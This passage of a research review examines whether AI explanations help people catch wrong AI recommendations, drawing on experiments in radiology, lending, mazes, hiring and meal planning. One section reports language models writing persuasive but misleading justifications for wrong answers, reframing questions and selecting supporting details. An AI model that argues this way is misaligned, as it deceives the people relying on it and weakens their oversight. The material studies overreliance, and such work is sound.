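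The rest doesn't look like error-catching either. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists went along with the model 30.4% of the time if they saw the steps and 30.6% of the time if they saw the standard output. Those who saw the steps did accept more of the correct diagnoses, 91% to 94% compared with 81% to 90%. So the steps seem to have reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance, which is useful but isn't evidence that they helped radiologists catch more errors. The 30.4% comes from only four cases, though, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on error-catching.

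Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning steps from the effect of the better diagnoses, and got mixed results. A regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct still favored the steps over the standard output (p = 0.016). But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. They object that this comparison drops the cases where the AI's help mattered most. That is true, but those are also the cases where one format gave a better answer than another. Twenty cases are probably too few to settle the question.

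More explanation is not always better. The ranked list was slightly longer than the step-by-step text and gave a reason for every option, yet when its first choice was wrong, radiologists usually followed it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options feel like a complete set, so people stop looking for a sixth. They also note that the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A radiologist in this experiment could therefore have improved her accuracy just by agreeing with the model more often, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that reviewers caught more errors.

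### Heatmaps for inspectors and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two older experiments that avoid the problem of unequal advice, because all participants in each saw scores from the same model. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, spending about ten seconds on each picture. They all saw a quality score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 suggested a defect. One group also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the board where the model detected a possible fault. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They all saw a similar score, and one group also saw a heatmap.

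Heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 among the radiologists. This is better evidence for explanations than the GPT-4 study, because the scores were equally accurate with and without heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues had predicted that heatmaps would make people more likely to follow correct scores and to overrule wrong ones.

In the factory, though, the software made few mistakes for workers to overrule. Performance here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of sound boards approved. The software alone scored 95.6% and detected 92.9% of defects, with two missed defects and three false alarms in 200 pictures. Even if every worker with a heatmap had corrected all five mistakes and every worker without one had accepted them all, the heatmap group would have been only 4.4 points ahead. At least 3.3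 points of its 7.7-point lead must therefore have come from pictures where the score was right, and the true share was probably much larger. The X-ray scores were wrong more often, in five of 50 images, so the whole 4.7-point gain there could in principle have come from catching errors.

Rudin would object that a heatmap doesn't explain much. In Rudin's example, two heatmaps of the same photograph, one for why it might be a Siberian husky and one for why it might be a flute, look almost the same. Such a map shows which parts of the image the software used, but not how it used them. For someone looking for a missing component, however, the location may be most of what they need, because they can check that spot themselves.

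The wider evidence is more mixed than these favorable results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported a benefit from the AI, but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. Some trials with doctors have found no effect.

### Lay readers and a silly reason

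The clearest example of a bad explanation exposing a wrong answer comes from a study of people with no medical training. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, asked 4,302 online workers to read one sentence from a radiology report, with the sentences around it, and decide whether it described something normal or abnormal. Some saw only the text, some also saw a label from a simple program, and others saw both the label and the words it was based on, for example that the program associated "normal" and "clear" with a normal finding. The data are from spring 2019, though the paper appeared in September 2025.

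Genc and colleagues had several people judge each sentence and counted the majority verdict. On sentences that both the program and people without AI had got wrong, the majority was right 25% of the time with the program's label alone and 50% of the time with the explanation. The program sometimes gave irrelevant words like "left" or "canal" as signs of an abnormality, and seeing them may have prompted people to think again.

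It would be a mistake to expect the same from every explanation.

The comparison uses only some of the 184 verdicts on sentences that people without AI had misjudged. On sentences they had judged correctly, explanations made no significant difference. When a program that matches single words is wrong, the reasons it gives look absurd, whereas a current language model would usually give a plausible one. The paper's abstract reports a larger benefit when the program was confident, but its regression results show a larger benefit when the program was unsure.

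### Explanations that people leave unread

All these experiments showed participants the explanation. In an office, reviewers may have to press a button to see it, and then it helps only those who do. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real loans of $10,000 using an AI's risk predictions. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalized borrowers for being female or not White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. They weren't necessarily correcting a wrong prediction, since the recommendation they rejected was the more profitable one, but they were objecting to a penalty that the score alone would have hidden.

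About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research. People whose bonus depended on repayment were especially likely to avoid explanations. The difference between them and other participants almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic information, so they were probably avoiding an uncomfortable discovery and not just extra reading.

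A second experiment removed the moral conflict and tested whether people recognize when an explanation would be useful. The AI had labelled a loan "high risk", and the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was a reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

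This news should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI based its label on the gap, the officer now has a good reason to discount the label, because the gap was harmless. If the label was based on something else, the certificate doesn't address it. She can't tell which is true without the explanation. Yet participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for it after the news. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment guided them through the logic. Chan concludes that people undervalue explanations even when these would complement what they already know and make their decisions more accurate. A loan officer who has just read a reassuring letter in the file may therefore be the least inclined to open the explanation, even though it would be most useful to her then.

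## The case that explanations make reviewers trust a wrong score

Chan's participants often left the explanation closed. If explanations mainly win trust, skipping them did the participants less harm than it seems. A loan officer who sees only a score of 17 for the fisherman will probably wonder why it is so high, and she has to open the file to find out. If the screen also shows a paragraph about his eight months without income and what they usually mean for repayment, she already has her answer. The paragraph may describe the model accurately and sound as if a careful colleague wrote it. But software produced it from the same data as the score, so it isn't a second opinion.

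How much an explanation should reassure her depends on how often wrong scores come with convincing explanations too. Suppose 80 of 100 scores are right, so the odds that any one score is right are 4 to 1. After she reads a convincing explanation, they become

new odds = old odds × (share of right scores with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong scores with one).

If 90% of right scores and 45% of wrong ones have convincing explanations, seeing one raises the odds that the score is right to 8 to 1. The lay readers in the radiology study by Genc and colleagues had some of this advantage, because their word-matching program gave silly reasons when it was wrong. But if software can write a convincing paragraph for 90% of wrong scores too, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the officer has no good reason to trust the score more.

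### How reasons could win unearned trust

Most explanations give reasons for the software's recommendation, right or wrong, and leave out the reasons against it. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked language models to explain wrong answers, and the explanations made those answers look right to people and to other models. The models often reframed the question or picked details that supported the answer. The human raters didn't agree well with one another, though, so it's hard to say how large the effect on people was.

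Readers may also take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. A colleague who explains a case clearly has usually understood it, but a language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. In an experiment first reported in December 2025, nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, reports that persuasive explanations made lay people trust the tool's verdict more, whether or not it was accurate. The physicians were much harder to mislead. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from an MIT medical engineering institute, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

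Reading an explanation can also feel like checking the score. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) suggests that explanations don't eliminate overreliance because people mostly decide by mental shortcuts. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial that suggests people easily adopt someone else's reasons. Fifty specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

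Neither option was wrong, so this trial measured agreement rather than missed errors. Every agent also gave reasons, so the trial doesn't show how many specialists would have followed a recommendation without reasons.

Each of these mechanisms calls for a different remedy. If explanations mislead because they are one-sided, showing the case against the recommendation should help. If they mislead because they are fluent, plainer wording should help. If people think they have checked the AI's answer when they have only read the reasons for it, requiring them to decide before they see the answer should help.

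### Camouflaged soldiers and beer reviews

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students search slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

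So explaining the aid's weaknesses made people more willing to follow it. Perhaps people see an error as an exception once they know its cause. The explanation was also about the aid in general, so students couldn't use it to tell which verdicts were wrong. When the aid was reliable, though, the same explanation corrected an unreasonable loss of trust.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of individual recommendations with 1,626 online workers. There were three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone who had AI help saw the full text, the AI's answer and its confidence.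 The explanation groups also saw highlighted words or sentences in the reviews, or a short written argument for the logic questions.

The logic questions are a particularly direct test of one-sided reasons because participants saw a competent case for whatever answer the AI gave. When the AI was right, they saw a shortened explanation from a test preparation book. When it was wrong, they saw a supporting argument that a researcher had written in the same tone and at a similar length.

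On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. On the beer reviews, it was 89% without explanations and 88% with them (p = 0.24). Bansal and colleagues measured missed errors on only a few items, because the AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 logic questions.

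On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw explanations were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone got these reviews right. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been correct, so they may have noticed some obvious AI mistakes and started to discount its explanations.

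Some participants saw explanations for both answers. This should help with a review that starts with praise and ends in disappointment, because a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop there. In a pilot, explaining both answers led to less overreliance than explaining one, but in the main study it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Another version showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Bansal and colleagues note that a person who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer.

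### When more agreement is an improvement

Defenders of explanations can reply that people should follow an AI more often if it is usually right. For yes-or-no decisions, the effect is easy to calculate. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, then

change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right recommendations) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong ones).

When 84% of scores are correct (p = 0.84), as in the review tasks, an explanation that makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept both correct and wrong scores adds 4.2 points of accuracy and subtracts 0.8. Accuracy rises by 3.4 points even though the explanation doesn't help people tell correct scores from wrong ones.

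But the same formula makes unchanged accuracy look worse. If people accept more recommendations of both kinds and accuracy stays the same, the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations must have risen 5.25 times as much as the rate for right ones. An explanation that increases agreement without changing accuracy has therefore led people to accept as many additional wrong recommendations as right ones, even though wrong ones are much rarer.

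Bansal and colleagues also object that in nearly all the earlier studies where explanations raised accuracy, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. If the only goal is to get people to agree with such a system, they could leave the decision to it. A reviewer is useful mainly in the 13% of cases the AI gets wrong. Still, where the law requires a human decision, bringing that person's accuracy closer to 87% is a benefit.

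### Screening health innovations

A 2024 experiment separates the effect of an AI's recommendation from the effect of its reasons. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organization that funds social enterprises. They made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should advance. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the setup in detail.

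Each person worked under two of three conditions. In every condition, they could read the full entry and open an AI-written summary of it while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. In the first condition they had nothing else. In the second they also saw GPT-4's pass-or-fail verdict on each of five criteria. In the third they saw the verdicts and about 200 words of reasoning for each. Few people could read all five explanations before the timer ran out, let alone compare them with the entry.

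| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement with no AI shown | With recommendation only | With recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation raised agreement by 19 points overall, and the reasons added only 2 more. But when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of judgment, such as whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time, the reasons raised agreement by about 12 more points (p = 0.006). On factual criteria, such as whether the team had a prototype, the reasons made no significant difference. Experts were about as susceptible to these rejections as students.

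These figures measure agreement, and GPT-4 may have been right to reject some entries that people liked. The 2025 paper reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but it attributes the improvement to the recommendations, because adding reasons did not improve quality further. This result therefore doesn't seem to resolve the worry about explanations.

Other versions of the paper are less favorable to the reasons. In the earlier version, screeners who saw only the recommendations chose better entries, as rated by outside judges, than people without AI or people who also saw reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a similar result for the newest version. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons led people to reject more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to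 advance. They also led to fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice, which suggests that people missed more of the AI's errors.

It isn't clear that the reasons made people worse at telling good entries from bad. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the newest version, says the reasons also reduced the number of weak entries that got through. That looks at least partly like a stricter signal detection threshold. "Wrong" here means that four experts disagreed about the promise of an untested idea, which is much less certain than a typing error in an applicant's income.

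When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds, screeners who saw its reasons were more likely to override it if they clicked the mouse more. Lane and colleagues estimate that the odds of an override were about a third higher with nearly three times as many clicks. They interpret the extra clicks as a sign of closer scrutiny, which suggests that reasons can give an attentive reader something to dispute. But the researchers didn't control how much anyone clicked, so screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to look for evidence to support their view.

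When the rejection was a matter of judgment, however, screeners who saw no reasons were more likely to follow GPT-4's advice to reject the entry if they clicked more. Lane and colleagues suspect that these screeners were looking for why the AI had rejected it, and that written reasons made others feel less need to look. Their explanation fits the idea that being given reasons feels like having checked, but it rests on the same kind of correlation.

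### Plain and persuasive narratives

If fluent writing wins trust, more persuasive writing might win more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026). They divided 320 online participants into eight groups of 40, one for each combination of two tasks and four displays. Participants judged either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. They had no fuller record to consult. One display showed only the table and prediction, and the other three added a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative explanation.

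The display affected how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03), but not in the order Marusich and colleagues had expected. Only the neutral narrative clearly increased reliance over the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive narrative came close, and reliance seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive one, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Neutral wording was apparently persuasive enough, and the exaggeration may have put people off. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found something similar using language models in place of human readers. The presence of an explanation raised the models' confidence, regardless of its content.

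Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.44), which by itself isn't evidence of harm. If the model is right 70% of the time and a narrative raises acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by 5 percentage points, accuracy improves by only 2 points, which a study with 40 people per group could easily miss.

When Marusich and colleagues split their results by whether the prediction was right, they found that narratives increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Catching errors depends on that ability, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance and call it exploratory, so it should be replicated.

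SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which participants caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes after reading its explanation, compared with 37.5% after seeing a number for its confidence instead. The researchers first published the work under a title containing the phrase "Persuasion Paradox". A revised version in August kept both figures but dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences in error-catching between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Even if the gap is real, it may have arisen because the confidence number helped people, not because the explanation hurt them.

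### Reasoning that crowds out private knowledge

One argument for disclosure is that reviewers who know what the model leaves out can correct for it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether reviewers still do this after reading the AI's reasoning. In their November 2025 experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. They saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience, and ten past hiring decisions to learn from. They made a decision before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a brief or an extensive account of the AI's reasoning.

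After 20 candidates, participants began to see a third rating, for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told everyone that the AI didn't have this rating. They had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the rating and less accurate than people with it.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
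| Agreement with the AI, extra rating for people | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained with the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Once they knew what the AI lacked, all three groups followed it less and became much more accurate. But agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points in the group without reasoning and by only about 9 points in the two groups with reasoning, so the reasoning reduced the correction by roughly a quarter. Chen and colleagues conclude that it led people to rely less on what they knew and the AI didn't.

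The smaller gains in accuracy make the damage look somewhat larger than it was. In the first 20 rounds, people who saw the reasoning did slightly better because they followed an AI that was more accurate than they were, which left them less room to improve later. The 3.2-point difference between the extensive group and the group without reasoning combines this early benefit with the later loss, so the loss is smaller than 3.2 points. Chen and colleagues also report only overall agreement and accuracy, not how many wrong recommendations people accepted.

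Participants made their own decision before they saw the recommendation, so the reasoning must have persuaded some people who already had a view, not just replaced the work of forming one. The brief and extensive versions had about the same effect. Both supported only the AI's recommendation, the extensive one with three lines of reasoning, so one-sidedness could still explain the result. The experiment didn't include a version with the case against the recommendation.

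### Reasons that provoke overrides

Explanations don't always increase agreement. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs business school at the University of Texas, describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Participants read short biographies, saw an AI's answer and the keywords behind it, and decided whether each person was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" instead of words about the job, but those overrides were no more accurate.

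Chan's lenders reacted similarly to signs of discrimination. These results count against the idea that any explanation wins trust. But people were responding to reasons they found objectionable, and such reasons don't always lead to wrong answers. A narrative explanation that doesn't mention gender gives them nothing to object to, even if gender affected the score.

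## The case that the effect depends on how hard the score is to check

Reading a loan file properly takes time, and most scores are right, so an officer who checks every score will spend most of that time confirming scores she could have accepted. Some researchers think this is why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. In their view, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the score easy enough to be worth doing. If checking is still laborious, people will tend to accept the score with or without an explanation.

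Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, and often decide it isn't worth it. On this view, overreliance isn't an unavoidable flaw in how people think.

### When a check is worth the time

A simple inequality captures the choice. A reviewer checks a score when

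p × q × V > c.

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the score is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find the error, V is the value of catching it, and c is the time and effort that checking takes.

Suppose a loan officer believes that 10% of scores are wrong. A check finds 80% of errors, and catching one is worth 50 minutes of her time, so a check is worth 0.10 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 minutes. Reading the file takes 6 minutes, so she skips it. An explanation that points her to the payslip might cut the check to 2 minutes, making it worthwhile. But suppose the explanation also sounds so sensible that she thinks only 3% of scores like this one are wrong. The check is now worth only 1.2 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes, so she skips it again.

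Both rival positions fit into this inequality. People who favor disclosure expect an explanation to lower c and perhaps raise q, while people who worry about misplaced trust expect it to lower p. With these numbers, a 2-minute check is worthwhile as long as the officer believes that more than 5% of scores are wrong, so an explanation can increase her trust and still do good if her estimate stays above 5%. But p is her belief, which may differ from the actual error rate. If her estimate falls below 5% while 10% of the scores are still wrong, she will skip a 2-minute check that is worth 4 minutes.

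A quick check can also replace a better one. Say that catching an error is worth 100 minutes of the officer's time. The full check is then worth 8 minutes and takes 6, so she reads the file even without an explanation. Now suppose she gets an explanation that allows a 1-minute check, which finds 40% of errors. After that check, reading the whole file would catch only about 4 more errors per 100 cases, so it would be worth about 4 minutes and still take 6. She stops after the first minute, and the share of errors she catches falls from 80% to 40%. This is a better use of her time by her own reckoning, but it leaves the applicants worse off.

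People rarely do this calculation as they work, and they can misjudge whether an explanation has become more or less useful. Chan's participants offered less for an explanation when it had become more useful to them. The inequality is better at predicting which way a change in the work will shift people's behavior than at predicting what any one person will do.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument with mazes, because a maze can be made harder without requiring special knowledge. Online participants chose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted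 path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, half from the first experiment | Less overreliance with the highlighted path |
| How visible the AI's mistake was | 286, all but 31 from earlier experiments | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
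| Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Price of getting an explanation | 76 | People gave up more pay for a path in harder mazes, and for a highlighted path than for written directions |

In a small maze, people can trace the route themselves about as easily as they can check a highlighted one, so the explanation saves them little effort. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, it saves them a lot. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, of 25 by 25 squares, but did not find one.

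In the second experiment, both explanations described the same path, but people had to follow the written one ("left, left, up, right") with their eyes, square by square. The written directions didn't reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. So the benefit of an explanation depended on how much effort it took to use, not on whether the information was on the screen. The written directions didn't increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust.

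In the most striking result, nobody followed the AI when its path turned blue, but this comes from only 15 people who each saw three wrong suggestions. Even if their 45 decisions were independent, the true rate of overreliance could be as high as about 6%. Still, it is plausible that people rarely follow an AI when the screen marks the exact spot where it went wrong.

These explanations gave visible proof of the mistake whenever an answer was wrong, which few real systems can do. An attribution for a wrong loan score, for example, may contain nothing that looks wrong. The stakes were also low, and some participants said they enjoyed the puzzles, which may have made them more willing to check the answers.

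Vasconcelos and colleagues also apply their argument to earlier studies. They suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and that the explanations for the logic questions may have been too hard to follow. Both accounts are plausible, but one or the other could explain almost any disappointing result after the fact. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance.

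### Explanations that prove the answer

Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. It may take a very long time to work out how to color a network with three colors so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a highlighted path through a maze makes the solution easy to check.

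Most explanations of scores describe how the model reached its answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right. For example, an AI that calls a film review positive can highlight some praise, but the reader still has to finish the review to find out whether the critic liked the film. By contrast, an AI that says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm can show a sentence from an encyclopedia, and a reader who trusts the encyclopedia can quickly confirm the answer.

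Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of a task and an explanation from earlier studies, and note whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. By their count, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. The pair did not do better in 21 of the other 24 cases. It did in the remaining three, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

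This pattern is a bit too neat to take at face value. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and they could easily have been more generous to the ones that had worked. Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is also a harder test than catching more errors. A display could double the number of errors a loan officer catches and still fail that test if the model alone is much more accurate than she is.

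Rudin objects that explanations from a second program sometimes misrepresent the model. Fok and Weld reply, in effect, that this hardly matters for a single decision if the explanation lets the person check the answer. A note that reads "monthly income 420, see the payslip on page 12" is useful to a loan officer even if the model gave more weight to something else, because she can turn to page 12 and see that the income is actually 4,200. An accurate list of the weights in a large model would be much less useful to her.

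Verification has limits even in mazes. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's argument is bad, but its answer could still be right. A person who rejects a wrong answer also has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 80% of the time alone, working with an AI that is right 10% of the time but whose answers she can check perfectly. She accepts its right answers and solves everything else herself, which makes her right 82% of the time. She wouldn't have this problem with a yes-or-no decision, because rejecting one answer gives her the other.

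### What an ideal reader would gain

Fok and Weld's argument fits with the theorem by Guo, Ustun and Hullman that an ideal reader learns nothing new from an explanation if she already has the inputs and the prediction. The paper also shows that she learns nothing new from the prediction if she has all of the model's inputs. This ideal reader knows how often every combination of facts leads to every outcome, and she never gets tired. Real people can still gain from an explanation if it saves them effort, as the highlighted paths did, or directs their attention to a fact they would have overlooked or misjudged.

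The theorem applies less directly to data errors because it assumes that the reader can see the values the model used, and the Allegheny workers couldn't. If the software had displayed a false zero, they would have learned nothing about the family that they couldn't learn from the database, but even an ideal worker would have learned something new about the software.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend working out how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. In their example with patient data and chest X-rays, an ideal reader who used all the information would do about 25% better than one who ignored it and made the same choice for every patient. No explanation could improve a person's choices by more than that, and someone who already reads X-rays well has less to gain. If the possible gain is tiny, we learn little about the explanation from a study that finds no benefit.

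Whether reviewers notice the right information may matter as much as how much effort checking takes. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations to highlight the information that people fail to use. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such an explanation in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. Unlike an ordinary attribution, it shows which features make the prediction informative beyond what people's own decisions already reflect. An online experiment compared each group's errors with those of people working alone. The reduction was larger for people who saw the new explanation alongside an ordinary attribution than for those who saw only the ordinary attribution or no explanation. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea to free text by training a language model to point out signals that the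 decision-maker has not used. Such a tool might flag the employer's letter for a loan officer who always checks income but tends to skim letters.

To build this kind of explanation, a bank would first have to record how people decide without it and collect the true outcomes.

### Two similar cases instead of a list of weights

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of explanation that call for different kinds of checking. They asked 26 people, most with technical backgrounds, to think aloud while making predictions. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a biography.

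The participants first worked alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction and one of two explanations. One was a feature attribution, shown as bars for the profiles and as highlighted words for the biographies. The other showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the AI was right on only 62.5% of the cases.

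| | Alone | With attribution | With two similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Profession, all cases | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| Profession, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, people shown attributions did much worse than they had on their own, while people shown similar cases did about as well as before. Both explanations helped when the AI was right. No one saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from the attribution rather than the prediction. The comparison between the two explanations is more reliable. However, each explanation's figure for wrong predictions comes from only 39 decisions, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call their statistics exploratory.

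The recordings suggest why similar cases worked better. To dispute an attribution, people had to decide whether a feature such as age should have a bar of that length, and many had no idea. Some then deferred to the AI. One participant said that the highlighted words made them "think less". With similar cases, people could check whether the AI had judged those cases correctly. If it had misjudged both, it was probably unreliable on the current case too. When the AI was wrong, participants who had been right on their own kept their answer in 13 of 15 cases if it had also misjudged both similar cases, but in only 7 of 13 if it had judged both correctly. In this small sample, the AI never misjudged both similar cases when its current prediction was right.

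Such a display could help the fisherman. If the officer sees two other applicants with seasonal incomes who were scored as high risk but repaid, she has a reason to doubt the score of 17, and the examples take only a minute to read. She probably also learns something new from them. An ideal reader would already know whether seasonal workers usually repay, but a loan officer in a city branch may not.

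The result also suggests that Fok and Weld's claim is too strong. Two similar cases are evidence of what a third person earns, but not proof. Copying their true answers would have been 63% accurate for income and 60% for profession. Participants still did better with these cases than participants or the AI did alone.

### Changing the work instead of the explanation

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, another solution is to make them do some of the work before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 online participants. They saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, with estimates of how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how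 similar it would taste.

Some participants saw all this immediately. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. For example, it might list the vegetables on a plate but not the rice.

On those meals, people with no AI picked the right ingredient to replace 49% of the time. When the AI's explanation was on the screen from the start, people did so only 8% of the time. The three designs that made people pause or act first raised this to 27%, reversing a little less than half of the drop, and did not differ significantly from each other. Researchers have also tested having people judge first, along with warnings about outliers, in experiments on apartment prices.

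The 8% figure fits poorly with the view that easy checks are enough. Comparing a short list with a photograph takes a few seconds, and the list did reveal the mistake. Perhaps people believed the AI was almost never wrong, so even a few seconds seemed wasteful. Or perhaps it didn't occur to them that they could check the list. The inequality applies to people who know that a check is available, and many of these participants may not have noticed that it was.

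Making people think first did not improve their overall accuracy. They picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the explanation immediately. Since they did 19 points better when the AI was wrong, they must have done about 5 points worse when it was right. People tended to trust and like the designs less when they did better on the AI's errors. The improvement in choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement was clear only among people who say they enjoy hard thinking.

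An officer who has already made her own decision has spent most of the time that checking takes, so comparing her decision with the score adds almost none. But she spends that time on every case, including the many where the score is right. With the first set of numbers for the inequality, she would spend 6 minutes per case on a check worth 4 minutes to her. A bank might still require officers to decide first, because a wrong refusal may harm the bank and the applicant far more than it harms the officer. The maze experiment with bonuses suggests that a gentler way to get the same result is to make catching errors more valuable to the reviewer.

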